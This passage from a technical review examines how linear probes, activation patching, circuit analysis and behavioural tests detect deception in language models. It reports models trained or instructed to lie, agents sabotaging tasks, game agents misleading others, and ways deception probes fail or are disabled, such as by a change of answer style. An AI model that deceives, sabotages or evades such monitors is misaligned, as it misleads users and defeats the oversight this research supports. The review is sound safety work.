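A linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the arbitrary ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra nonlinear layer scored 97.3% on the real labels but 92.8% on the arbitrary ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Its high accuracy on the real labels is weaker evidence about ELMo because the probe could learn almost any labelling of the words, which is one argument for using linear probes.

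This comparison can also change which layer looks better. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%). But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer made it easier to identify the word.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticised the design of control tasks. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere. This makes the task unlike natural language, and the best way to do it is to memorise the labels. Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a baseline for probes. In a study of deception, researchers could give each scenario an arbitrary label, train a probe on some wordings of the scenarios and test it on others. If the probe did well, it could be recognising the scenarios, and it might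 do the same when trained on the real labels.

Because control tasks use arbitrary labels, they can't rule out that the real label coincides with some other property that the model does encode.

### When two labels coincide in training

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied such a coincidence with a game. The prompt states that an "access flag" is 0 or 1, and the user introduces themselves as an ally or a rival. The model is supposed to tell allies the true value and rivals the opposite. It answers with one of two code letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial so that a probe can't succeed just by reading the letter.

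Suppose researchers have no confirmed examples of lying, so they train a probe to predict the true value using only conversations with allies. The probe could be tracking the true value or the answer that the game's rules require, which is also the model's output whenever it plays correctly.

| User | True value | Answer the game calls for | Reading if the probe tracks the truth | Reading if the probe tracks the answer |
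|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | Low | Low |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | High | High |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | Low | High |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | High | Low |

In the two ally rows, the labels and the readings are the same under both interpretations. Jayabahu calls this matching of labels perfect aliasing. A truth probe and an answer probe trained on these rows would be identical, and more ally conversations wouldn't help separate them. Only the rival rows can do that, because the two labels are opposites there. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.1 for the truth on those rows, it must have one of 0.9 for the answer.

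One of the models was a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B that Jayabahu had rewarded for lying to rivals until it did so every time. At the last layer, a truth probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations, averaged over three training runs. A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation with the true value as the label, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The true value could still be read from the activations, so the first probe's low score did not mean that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

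This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels, because the second probe also had about 700 training examples, compared with 350 for the first, and half of its examples came from the situation in which both probes were tested. The prompt also stated the value, so the second probe may have read a copy of it. Jayabahu tested this with a version in which the model had to compare the lengths of two queues to work out the value. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation did no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated value was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against copying, although none of the models lied reliably in that version of the game.

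A probe trained on ally conversations doesn't always track the model's answer. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the true value was, the ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. The training labels are consistent with both the truth and the answer, so something else determines which one the probe tracks. Testing on more honest examples can't show which it is. For one prompt given to a Llama model, two probes were perfect on held-out ally conversations, but on the rival conversations one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

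Researchers can fix this by training and testing the probe on cases where the two labels disagree. But this requires confirmed examples of deception, which they may not have if they haven't yet caught the model lying.

### Recoverable but unused

Even the probe with an AUROC of 1.000 may have read information that the model didn't use. Jayabahu tested this by adding each probe's direction to the activations in varying amounts. In the Gemma model that had learned to lie from rewards, adding the direction of the better truth probe made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

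Another Gemma model lied because of an instruction in its prompt. When the true value was 1 and the better probe's direction was added, the share of truthful answers to rivals ranged from 37% to 52%, depending on the amount added. With the direction from the worse probe, which was trained only on ally conversations, the share ranged from 16% to 93%, so that direction had more influence on the output. Since every trial received the same intervention, the experiment can't show whether it changed the model's information about the truth or just favoured one answer.

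This doesn't matter for some purposes. A deception monitor only needs a signal that reliably accompanies deception. Gupta and colleagues point out that a direction can be useful for detection even if steering with it fails.

### Probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues built two widely tested deception probes for Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Von Klinski and colleagues describe the training data for both. For the first probe, the model received true scientific statements and an instruction to be honest or dishonest. A logistic regression learned to predict the instruction from the activations at each token except the statement's last five. Before those five tokens, the statement could still have ended truthfully or falsely. For the second probe, the model played characters who had a reason to tell the truth or to deceive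 someone.

Probes trained on contrasting instructions scored AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception that wasn't in their training data. This test was harder than most because the probes had to generalize from simple instructions to more elaborate scenarios. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their probes might detect the topic of deception instead of deception itself.

The probe may also be detecting the instruction, since that was the training label too. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) separated instructions to lie from actual lies. He trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 models using the same kind of contrast, and found that in 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples the model may have answered correctly despite being told to lie. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 0.998 when the model had lied and 0.999 when it hadn't.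 The probe apparently detected the instruction to deceive, whether or not the model followed it. Kumar notes that it might have detected an intention to deceive, but the simpler explanation is that it responded to the prompt.

Gupta and colleagues tried these two probes on harmless material, where the probes raised false alarms on most recitals but far fewer translations. False content alone can't explain this difference, because the model repeated someone else's lie in both tasks. For instance, an actor had to recite the excuse "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." The framing of the task seems to matter too.

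When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe raised false alarms in 96% of cases and the instruction probe in only 4%. Both rates were below 36% when it spoke as an alien newly arrived on Earth. But in Gupta and colleagues' example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so some of its answers may not have been false. These results may not carry over to other probes, but they do show that a high AUROC on one set of lies gives little protection against false alarms on harmless material.

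Von Klinski and colleagues tested a wider range of probes on replies from characters such as a flat-earther and an ancient astronomer. Most of the probes separated the characters' false replies from the default assistant's true ones reasonably well. However, the prompt alone was enough to identify the false replies. When they compared true and false replies to the same character's prompt, the AUROC of the Goldowsky-Dill instruction probe on Llama fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and the role-play probe's fell from 0.941 to 0.819.

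A further test suggests that this is partly because the probes respond to obedience. The model had to answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets, and the researchers compared the activations for "(13)", which is correct but disobeys the instruction, with those for "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it. On tests of this kind, the instruction probe's AUROC for truth was 0.170 and the role-play probe's was 0.393, so both tended to give higher honesty scores to obedient wrong answers than to disobedient correct ones. This resembles the problem in the access-flag game, because developers train models to be honest, so honesty and obedience usually occur together.

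Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts, adding questions for which the prompt demanded the wrong answer. On Llama, its AUROC was 1.000 on the obedience test, which is unsurprising because they had designed the training data to separate truth from obedience. Its AUROC was 0.976 with the shared character prompts, which suggests that separating the two also helped elsewhere. Other confounds probably remain. On a newer Gemma model, a probe from earlier work was nearly perfect on all three of their tests for known confounds, but its AUROC was 0.171 with the shared character prompts.

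Gupta and colleagues also disagree with von Klinski and colleagues about what a good probe should do. Gupta and colleagues treat an actor's false line as honest, so a probe that flags it is wrong. Von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther's false reply as a lie because it contradicts what the default assistant would say, even if the model is only playing a part. A probe that tracked truth perfectly would do well on the flat-earther test and badly on the actor test. Whether this makes it a bad probe depends on how the researchers defined the concept.

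### Style and training data

Kumar also asked the Gemma 3 models to answer in eight styles, including pirate, Shakespearean and sarcastic. A probe trained on ordinary answers from the largest model (27 billion parameters) had an AUROC of 0.993 on ordinary answers but averaged 0.485, about chance, across the eight styles. A user could therefore disable the detector by asking for a different style, even without meaning to evade it.

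Kumar then added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probe on the other four. The average AUROC was 0.983, and Kumar concluded that the fragility came from narrow training data. However, the first experiment used layer 27 of the network and the second used layer 34, where a probe trained without the extra styles already averaged 0.921 on the same four test styles. Most of the apparent recovery from 0.485 therefore did not come from the new training data. The extra styles still produced a worthwhile gain from 0.921 to 0.983, which reduced the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order from about 8% to 2%. On sarcastic answers, the AUROC rose from 0.793 to 0.932. But the improved probe may only have become better at recognising an instruction to lie, whatever the style of the answer.

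Probes can still compare well with other detectors. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested them on agents that sabotaged their tasks. At a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than a separate language model monitoring the agent, the agent monitoring itself, or the agent's own report. The probes had a smaller advantage by AUROC on a benchmark of sabotage tasks, where they were ahead for two of the three largest models. They did much worse on the smallest model of each family.

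### What to ask of a probe result

Before accepting a claim that a probe detects deception, readers should be able to find the following in the study.

- A description of what the training label recorded. It may have been the truth of a sentence, an instruction to lie or a judge's verdict, and these can differ.
- Deceptive and honest examples that match in topic, length and tone. Gupta and colleagues include this in their checklist, along with harmless examples that look deceptive.
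- Test cases in which the concept and its likely confounds point in opposite directions, such as a correct answer that disobeys an instruction.
- A test on topics and prompts that were absent from training, using a layer, a set of tokens and a threshold that the researchers chose beforehand. Results for other layers should be available too.
- The detection rate at a stated false positive rate, with both counted per answer or both per conversation. The study should also give the number of deceptive examples, the uncertainty and the precision at a realistic base rate.
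- Baselines, including a probe trained on arbitrary labels and a classifier that uses only the text. If the text classifier does as well, reading the activations has added nothing.
- When a study compares models or prompts, results for one fixed probe as well as for probes retrained on each condition. With 14 prompts for the same Llama model, Jayabahu got AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 by retraining and from 0.875 to 1.000 with a fixed probe. A fixed probe isn't always better, though. One that had learned from stated values fell to 0.282 when a model had to infer the value, while retrained probes reached 1.000.
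- A conclusion no broader than the test. "A linear probe can recover the instruction to lie from layer 20 on these prompts" is a claim that a probe can support. "The model knows it is lying" also needs evidence about what the model takes to be true and whether it uses that information.

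## Testing a concept with interventions and circuits

If a probe classifies "Sydney is the capital" as false, researchers still have to test whether the travel assistant uses that information. They can rerun the same input with one vector altered, so any difference in the output must come from the alteration. Most mistakes in this kind of work come from misinterpreting what the altered vector represented.

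### Patching one pair of prompts

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". To find where the model handles the landmark, researchers need a second prompt that differs only in the landmark, such as "The Louvre is in". They run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. Then they run it on the Colosseum prompt, but replace the activations at one place, for example the output of the fifth layer's MLP block, with the saved ones, which the later layers then use. If the model is now more likely to answer "Paris", the activations at that place carry information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The researchers repeat this for every layer.

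The choice of second prompt determines which components the experiment can find. An Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would pick out components that deal with language. A component that does the same thing on both prompts, perhaps establishing that the answer is a place, won't show up, even if the model couldn't answer without it.

Researchers usually measure the effect with logits, which are the model's raw scores for each token. Call the Colosseum prompt clean and the Louvre prompt corrupted. Suppose that "Rome" beats "Paris" by 4 in the clean run and trails it by 3 in the corrupted run. Copying one clean activation into the corrupted run raises the difference from −3 to 2.25. The share of the gap that this patch recovers is

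$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.25 + 3}{4 + 3} = 0.75.$$

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to most other measures because it ignores components that raise both cities' logits equally. It also shows partial effects. A patch that moved the difference from −3 to −1 would leave "Paris" ahead, so the number of right answers would not change.

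### Necessary, sufficient or only influential

Copying clean activations into the corrupted run is called denoising, and it tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run is called noising, and it tests whether the original activations were necessary. The two tests can disagree. Suppose component C produces the right answer from the outputs of A and B:

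| How C works | Clean A copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted A copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No change, because B is still corrupted | The behaviour breaks |
| C needs either A or B | The behaviour returns | No change, because B is still clean |

Denoising alone would miss A in the first case, and noising alone would miss it in the second. Both arrangements can occur in real models. The first resembles a later attention head that depends on an earlier one, and the second resembles two heads that can each do the same job.

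Showing that an activation is "sufficient" for a behaviour also proves less than it might seem to, because a clean activation from a late layer already includes the results of all the clean layers before it. For example, copying the final layer's whole vector would restore the behaviour perfectly without showing how the model produced it.

Ablation needs no second prompt. The simplest kind replaces a component's output with zeros, but zero has no special meaning to the network, and the later layers may receive numbers unlike any they met in training. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of prompts. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant, such as the fact that the text is in English. Researchers ablate a direction $\hat{w}$ of length 1 as in the praise example:

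$$h' = h - (\hat{w}^\top h)\,\hat{w}.$$

If a behaviour fails after researchers remove part of a model's computation, the behaviour depended on that part, at least on the prompts tested. The removed part may, however, have contributed something other than the concept under study.

Steering, $h' = h + \alpha\hat{w}$, supports the weakest claim. A change in the output shows that adding the vector can influence the output, but the model may never produce the behaviour that way without the intervention.

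### From components to a circuit

Much of the work on circuits uses GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. The residual stream is a running total, so each component's input is a sum of what earlier components have added to it. Each term in that sum is an edge from a sender to a receiver, and GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of edges. Patching an edge changes only what that receiver gets from that sender.

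Edge attribution patching estimates all of their effects at once. Researchers run the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt, then compute gradients, which measure how much the logit difference $L$ would respond to a small change in each component's input. The estimate for the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = \left(a_u^{\text{corrupted}} - a_u^{\text{clean}}\right)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial\,\text{input}_v},$$

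where $a_u$ is what $u$ writes. If its output changes by (−2, 1) between the prompts and the gradient at $v$ is (1.5, 0), the score is −3, so patching this edge should lower the logit difference by about 3. Researchers keep the edges with the largest scores, positive or negative, and call the result a circuit. The estimate assumes that effects are proportional to changes, which often isn't true. A head that already puts all its attention on one position may have a gradient near zero, even though a full patch would redirect it. Researchers therefore check the chosen edges with real patches.

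They then score the circuit by its faithfulness, which is how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour when they ablate everything outside it. A standard test uses sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the answer is "Mary". Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the usual score for this task as

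$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{logit difference with only the circuit intact}}{\text{logit difference of the full model}} \times 100.$$

If the full model's score for "Mary" is 4 higher than for the alternative, and the circuit's is 3.4 higher, the circuit recovers 85% of the difference. The whole network would recover 100%, so the percentage means little without the circuit's size. Heimersheim and Nanda find 80% from a hundredth of the components more impressive than 90% from a tenth. Some heads consistently lower the score of the right answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can exceed 100% while missing part of the mechanism.

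### Four ways to be misled

An intervention may change the output simply by damaging the model. In the Louvre run above, "Rome" scored 3 below "Paris". A patch that damaged the model so badly that every token got the same score would bring the difference to 0, which counts as a recovery of 3/7, or 43%. Looking at the two logits separately helps to detect this. For an ablation, the control is to remove many random sets of components of the same size, from the same layers and about as active. If removing fifteen chosen components lowers accuracy by 40 points and removing fifteen random ones lowers it by 35, most of the effect is general damage. When the ablation removes a direction, a random direction is too weak a control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it hardly overlaps with the activations and removing it does almost nothing. A direction for an unrelated concept, along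 which the activations vary just as much, is a fairer control.

Backup components cause the opposite error, making a component look less important than it is. In the "John and Mary" task, some heads copy the right name to the output. When researchers ablate one of them, another head that previously did little takes over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such compensation made up about 70% of the loss, so a head that contributed 2 to the logit difference would appear to contribute 0.6. To avoid this, researchers can also ablate the suspected backups, or hold later components at their normal values so they can't compensate.

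Even without compensation, removing a feature may have little effect because the model stores the same information elsewhere. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small and found fifteen features that each responded strongly to one name in this task. Ablating a feature cut the model's preference for its name by 0.7 logits, against an average preference of 3.73. Yet with all fifteen ablated, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts. The features accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations, so the model may also have stored the names elsewhere. More selective features tended to have less effect on the output (a correlation of −0.56), so selectivity is not good evidence that a feature is important. When Munigety changed the prompts, ablating the features had much less effect, even where they responded as before, so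 a feature can still detect a name when the causal claim about it no longer holds.

A third difficulty is that the result may depend on the kind of ablation. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same method. The studies differed in whether they replaced whole components or single edges, what they replaced them with, and at which tokens. When Miller and colleagues varied such choices on published circuits, the faithfulness scores often changed a great deal. The choice of replacement partly determines what the circuit has to do. With mean ablation over sentences about giving, everything outside the circuit still carries the information that somebody is giving something, so the circuit doesn't have to supply it, whereas under zero ablation it does. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score other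 models' answers, recommends zero ablation only when there is no contrasting pair of texts. A circuit's score should come with a description of the ablation and, ideally, the score under at least one other kind.

Finally, an intervention can change the output by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a vector has two entries. The first is 1 for Rome and −1 for Paris, but no later component reads it. The second controls the answer, but it is always 0 on these prompts. A researcher patches along the diagonal direction, halfway between the two entries, from a Rome run (1, 0) into a Paris run (−1, 0). Matching the Rome run along the diagonal means adding (1, 1), which gives (0, 1). The second entry is now 1 and the answer changes, so the diagonal looks like the model's "city direction". But the change in the first entry has no effect on the answer, and the second entry is nonzero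 only because of the patch. Copying the whole vector from the Rome run would have exposed the mistake, because the second entry would have stayed at 0 and the answer wouldn't have changed. For steering, researchers can similarly check whether ordinary prompts ever produce activations like the steered ones.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain that appeared to respond. They had tested many places without correcting for the number that would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar results from neural networks. Probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and feature attribution, which marks the parts of an input that most affect the output, have all produced plausible findings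 in networks with random weights. The same is true even of causal abstraction, which matches a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm and tests the match by intervening.

Their remedy is to run the same method on randomised copies of the network. If $B$ is the number of copies, and $k$ of them give a result at least as good as the real network's, then

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + B}.$$

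In a test of this kind on BERT, an older language model, probes on every layer beat guessing at telling positive from negative film reviews, but none did significantly better than probes on 20 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. The test could easily have missed a real but modest difference, because with 20 copies the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048, and a single copy that does as well as the original raises it to 0.095.

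Random networks can do well on such tasks because their scrambled vectors still depend on the words in the text. A probe can learn which scrambled vector goes with "dreadful". The vectors do contain that information, but the probe's success is no evidence of what the model learned in training. Someone with a new deception probe could run the same transcripts through a randomised copy of the model and train a second probe on the copy's vectors. If the second probe does as well, the first may only be picking up words. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues themselves call passing this test a very low bar. A probe that detects obedience rather than deception could also pass, for example, because a trained model represents both.

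### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even in a trained network, the evidence may fit several explanations equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could in principle determine it, and the same question arises for circuits. For example, the logical function XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of A and B is true, can be computed in different ways. One method computes "A or B" and "A and B", then outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then outputs 1 if either is true.

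| A, B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answers are always the same, so researchers have to examine the network's internals. But a single neuron can often be interpreted in more than one way. If a neuron adds its inputs A and B, its activation is 0, 1, 1 or 2 in the four rows of the truth table. The neuron computes "A or B" if activations above 0.5 count as "on", and "A and B" if the threshold is 1.5.

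In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's answers perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. Interventions didn't single out one explanation either. For each of two candidate algorithms, they looked for neurons that could stand for its intermediate steps. They then changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked that the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways of matching steps to neurons.

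The number of explanations grew with the size of the network, from a median of 38 circuit readings with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, which offers some hope for language models, since their neurons must support many tasks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues accept that results from toy networks may not hold for large ones, but they think anyone who says the problem disappears with size should show why.

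If the aim is to predict or steer the output, any circuit that does so reliably is enough. If the aim is to monitor for deception, one circuit may not be enough. If a second route can also produce deceptive answers, someone who watches only the first will miss them, and this can happen even when the first circuit has a perfect faithfulness score.

### Tracing a probe's direction to its sources

A probe and a circuit answer different questions about the same network, and the residual stream makes it possible to connect them. Because the vector that a probe reads is a sum of what each component wrote, the probe's score splits into one part per component:

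$$w^\top h_\ell = w^\top h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(w^\top \text{Attn}_k + w^\top \text{MLP}_k\right).$$

The praise direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the vector (5, 5, 1) gave a reading of 7. Suppose the vector started as (1, 0, 1), an attention head added (4, 0, 0) and an MLP block added (0, 5, 0). These three vectors contribute 0.6, 2.4 and 4 to the reading, so the MLP block contributed most. But it may only have passed on something it received from an earlier head, so we have to keep tracing backwards.

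Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, did this for probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. They replaced the MLP blocks with transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate a block's computation with a few active features. For each prompt they traced which features raised the probe's score and, separately, which features raised the logit of the next token. Then they ablated the features that appeared in only one of the two traces, or in both. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model:

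| Features removed | Toxicity score (102.5 before) | Next token changed | Truthfulness score (41.9 before) | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the probe's trace | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's trace | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying" use separate circuits. The toxicity figures fit that idea, but if the probe's score can fall by more than half without changing a single next token, the model may not have been using that representation to choose the token at all. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, this would count against calling the representation a belief, at least until someone finds an output that depends on it. The fall in the score is also unsurprising, because the researchers chose the features for their contribution to it. The main results include no random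 set of features of equal size, so it's hard to tell how much of the 100% in the second row is damage that any intervention of that size would cause.

Truthfulness, the closest of the four to belief, gave the least clear separation. Most of its score depended on features that also affected the next token. In a small Llama model, removing the features found only in the truthfulness probe's trace did not change the score.

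The tracing was more useful for showing what the probes had learned. One of the most informative features for the truthfulness probe responded to the names of cities and countries, probably because many false statements in the data were about capitals. The most informative feature for the sentiment probe's score was about equally active for good and bad reviews. Researchers can use findings like these to decide which confounds to test next, for example by running the truthfulness probe on false statements that mention no places.

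Researchers can also start with a direction and test how it affects behaviour. Suppose they have a candidate deception direction for the travel assistant, which tells the customer that Australia's capital is "Sydney" but enters "Canberra" in the company's record. They ablate the direction at every layer. If the direction carried the deception, the assistant should now tell the customer "Canberra" and still enter "Canberra" in the record. If the record changes too, they have probably damaged the assistant's knowledge of capitals. If the assistant also stops following harmless instructions, such as a request to answer in brackets, the direction may have carried obedience. If nothing changes, they should train a new probe on the altered activations, because the information may have survived along other directions.

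### Stating the assumptions

Each step of that test relies on assumptions that the test doesn't establish. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers should state these assumptions, as economists do when they claim that a policy caused an effect. Patching assumes that the circuit includes every pathway that matters, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and that the chosen measure captures the behaviour of interest. A circuit can have a high faithfulness score even if any one of these is false. Probing with ablation assumes that the concept is confined to a small part of the activation space, that the ablation removes all of it, and that the change in behaviour reflects the concept.

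They ask that an abstract state whether a paper makes a causal claim and, if so, how the study supports it. They also ask that the main text list the assumptions, test at least one or state what would count against each, and explain how the conclusions would change if they failed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further in one respect by making falsifiability part of the definition of a mechanistic explanation.

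Lin and Liu support their case with an audit of ten well-known papers. None had a section on such assumptions, and eight relied at least partly on a score like faithfulness instead. A second audit found no such section in any of 30 papers, but this is weak evidence because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, where such a section wouldn't appear. The two coders also often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions. The argument doesn't depend on these audits, however, because the dormant route above shows that an intervention can have exactly the predicted effect while the explanation is wrong.

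One objection is that such sections would soon become boilerplate. That seems likely if authors only have to list assumptions, and less likely if they have to say which result would have changed their minds.

### How far circuits have reached

None of the circuits described here is a circuit for belief or deception. The best-understood ones copy a repeated name, choose between "John" and "Mary", or add numbers in toy models. Others recall an athlete's sport or complete the documentation of a short computer program. Barez and colleagues say it isn't clear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that matter most for safety. Intervening on the refusal direction can control a more complicated behaviour, but the direction is not a circuit and doesn't explain how the model decides what to refuse.

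Circuit analysis works on tasks whose answer is usually a single token, which the logit difference measures well, and where changing a word or two gives a corrupted prompt that is otherwise identical. Deception lacks these features. A deceptive reply may run to several sentences, and there are many ways to mislead or be honest. Changing "rival" to "ally" in a prompt removes the reason to deceive, but it also changes what the model has to do, so patching between the two prompts could find the components that handle the instruction instead of those that produce the deception.

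## Testing a concept through behaviour

To find out why a model said something false, researchers have to change one thing at a time. Changing "rival" to "ally" is a poor behavioural test because it changes more than one thing.

Researchers can't infer a model's belief from a single action if they don't know the model's goal. But if they change only what the model could believe, and its action changes to match, this is evidence that the action depended on the belief.

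### One false statement, three changes

Suppose the travel assistant has a file showing that a hotel's pool is closed in June. Its prompt contains an instruction to describe all facilities as open and mentions a commission for each booking at this hotel. A customer asks whether the pool will be open in June, and the assistant says it will. The assistant may have misread the file, be obeying the instruction, or be misleading the customer to get the booking.

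Researchers can change the original prompt in three ways, each tested separately. They can add a note that the customer has the same file open. The note shouldn't reveal what the file contains, or a model that misread the file could correct itself. They can make the commission the same for every hotel, so the assistant gains nothing by favouring this one. Or they can delete the instruction and leave the commission in place.

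| Why the assistant said "open" | Customer has the file | Commission is the same everywhere | Instruction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Still "open" | Still "open" | Still "open" |
| Obedience | Still "open" | Still "open" | "Closed" |
| Strategic deception | "Closed" | "Closed" | Still "open" |

Answers vary from run to run, so the researchers would compare rates. If 80 of 100 answers are false at the start, and 79, 81 and 6 are false after the three changes, obedience is the best explanation. If the model is making a mistake, none of the changes should affect the rate, but the same is true if it ignores the added notes. Moving the line about the pool to the top of the file would help distinguish these cases, because it should reduce false answers if the model is making a mistake but not under the other two explanations.

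A model might also have learned to be careful whenever a prompt mentions that someone has a file open. To test for this habit, researchers can change the prompt to say that the customer has a different hotel's file open. The wording is almost the same, but the lie would still work, so a strategic deceiver should keep telling it.

### Changing what the listeners know

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) varied what the listeners knew in a game where no model was instructed to deceive. Four agents each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which gives 2 points to an agent alone in the room, 1 point each to two agents, and nothing to three or more. An agent that enters the fourth room, the "death room", loses a point. One agent knows which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone does. Because there are only three food rooms for four agents,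 the informed agent can gain if another agent enters the death room, but it can also get the full 2 points honestly.

Each of eight models played the informed agent in 49 games. The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of games overall, and rates for individual models ranged from 6% to 100%. Casey and colleagues then told all four agents that one of them knew which room was the death room, without revealing which agent it was. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. In another version, they told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal, and only one model changed its behaviour.

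The first result is consistent with strategic deception, since misleading others is riskier when they know that someone has the facts. But the other agents also received the new sentence, so they could ask who knew. The informed agent may have been responding to their questions, or it may have taken the sentence as a hint to share what it knew. Telling only the informed agent that the others had been warned would help separate these explanations. The second result is weak evidence about incentives, because the informed agent could avoid the fatal room anyway. The change made the outcome worse for the others, which might not affect a model that treated the scenario as a game.

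The result also depends on a broad definition of deception. Casey and colleagues count an agent as deceptive if it suggests the death room to another agent or stays silent while one heads there. They classified only one of the 392 games under false statements, though other games may contain them too, since each game has a single category. Still, a detector of known falsehoods would probably miss most of this behaviour.

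### Whether the falsehood pays

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit or deny it. A quarter of the time, it trades and denies it. The transcript looks deceptive, but the denial came from a coin flip and wasn't selected for its effect on anyone.

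To test whether a real model's denial depends on what it gains, Shkolnikov compares denying the trade after making it, which protects the model's gains, with falsely confessing to it, which gains the model nothing. If the model favours only the profitable falsehood, he takes this as evidence that the benefit of misleading influenced its choice. He also recommends checking the scores the model gives to possible answers, because random sampling sometimes produces an answer that the model scored lower than the truth.

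This comparison isn't enough, because a model that always prefers "no" would produce the same pattern. Its "no" would be false after a trade and true otherwise. Changing what the listener knows is a better test, since a fixed preference for "no" shouldn't weaken when the manager already has the trading record. In experiments on two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found some behaviour that looked deceptive but didn't come from the proposed mechanism. In other cases, what the listener knew did affect the model's preference for a deceptive answer.

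Even this wouldn't show where the goal came from. The travel company's prompt gives the model the goal of earning commission, and the rules of the game give it the goal of scoring points. A model can deceive strategically in pursuit of a goal that someone gave it, so the same behaviour can be both obedient and strategically deceptive. The source of the goal matters a great deal if researchers want to claim that the model developed a deceptive aim of its own, though it makes little difference to the misled customer.

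### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that behaviour across many contexts should be the basis for attributing mental states to models. They consider internal methods too fragile to support such attributions alone, partly because the results depend on the categories the researcher chooses. In work on models that predict moves in the board game Othello, for example, labelling the board by black and white gave very different results from labelling it by "mine" and "yours".

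Their main example is the difference between belief and acceptance, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Someone who accepts a claim treats it as good enough to act on, whether or not they believe it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent while preparing the defence, but not when deciding whether to lend the client money. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptances vary with what is at stake. Accepted claims could still influence a model's output, span different topics and be fairly coherent, so they could meet much of Herrmann and Levinstein's standard for belief. A probe that separates true from false statements wouldn't distinguish them from beliefs.

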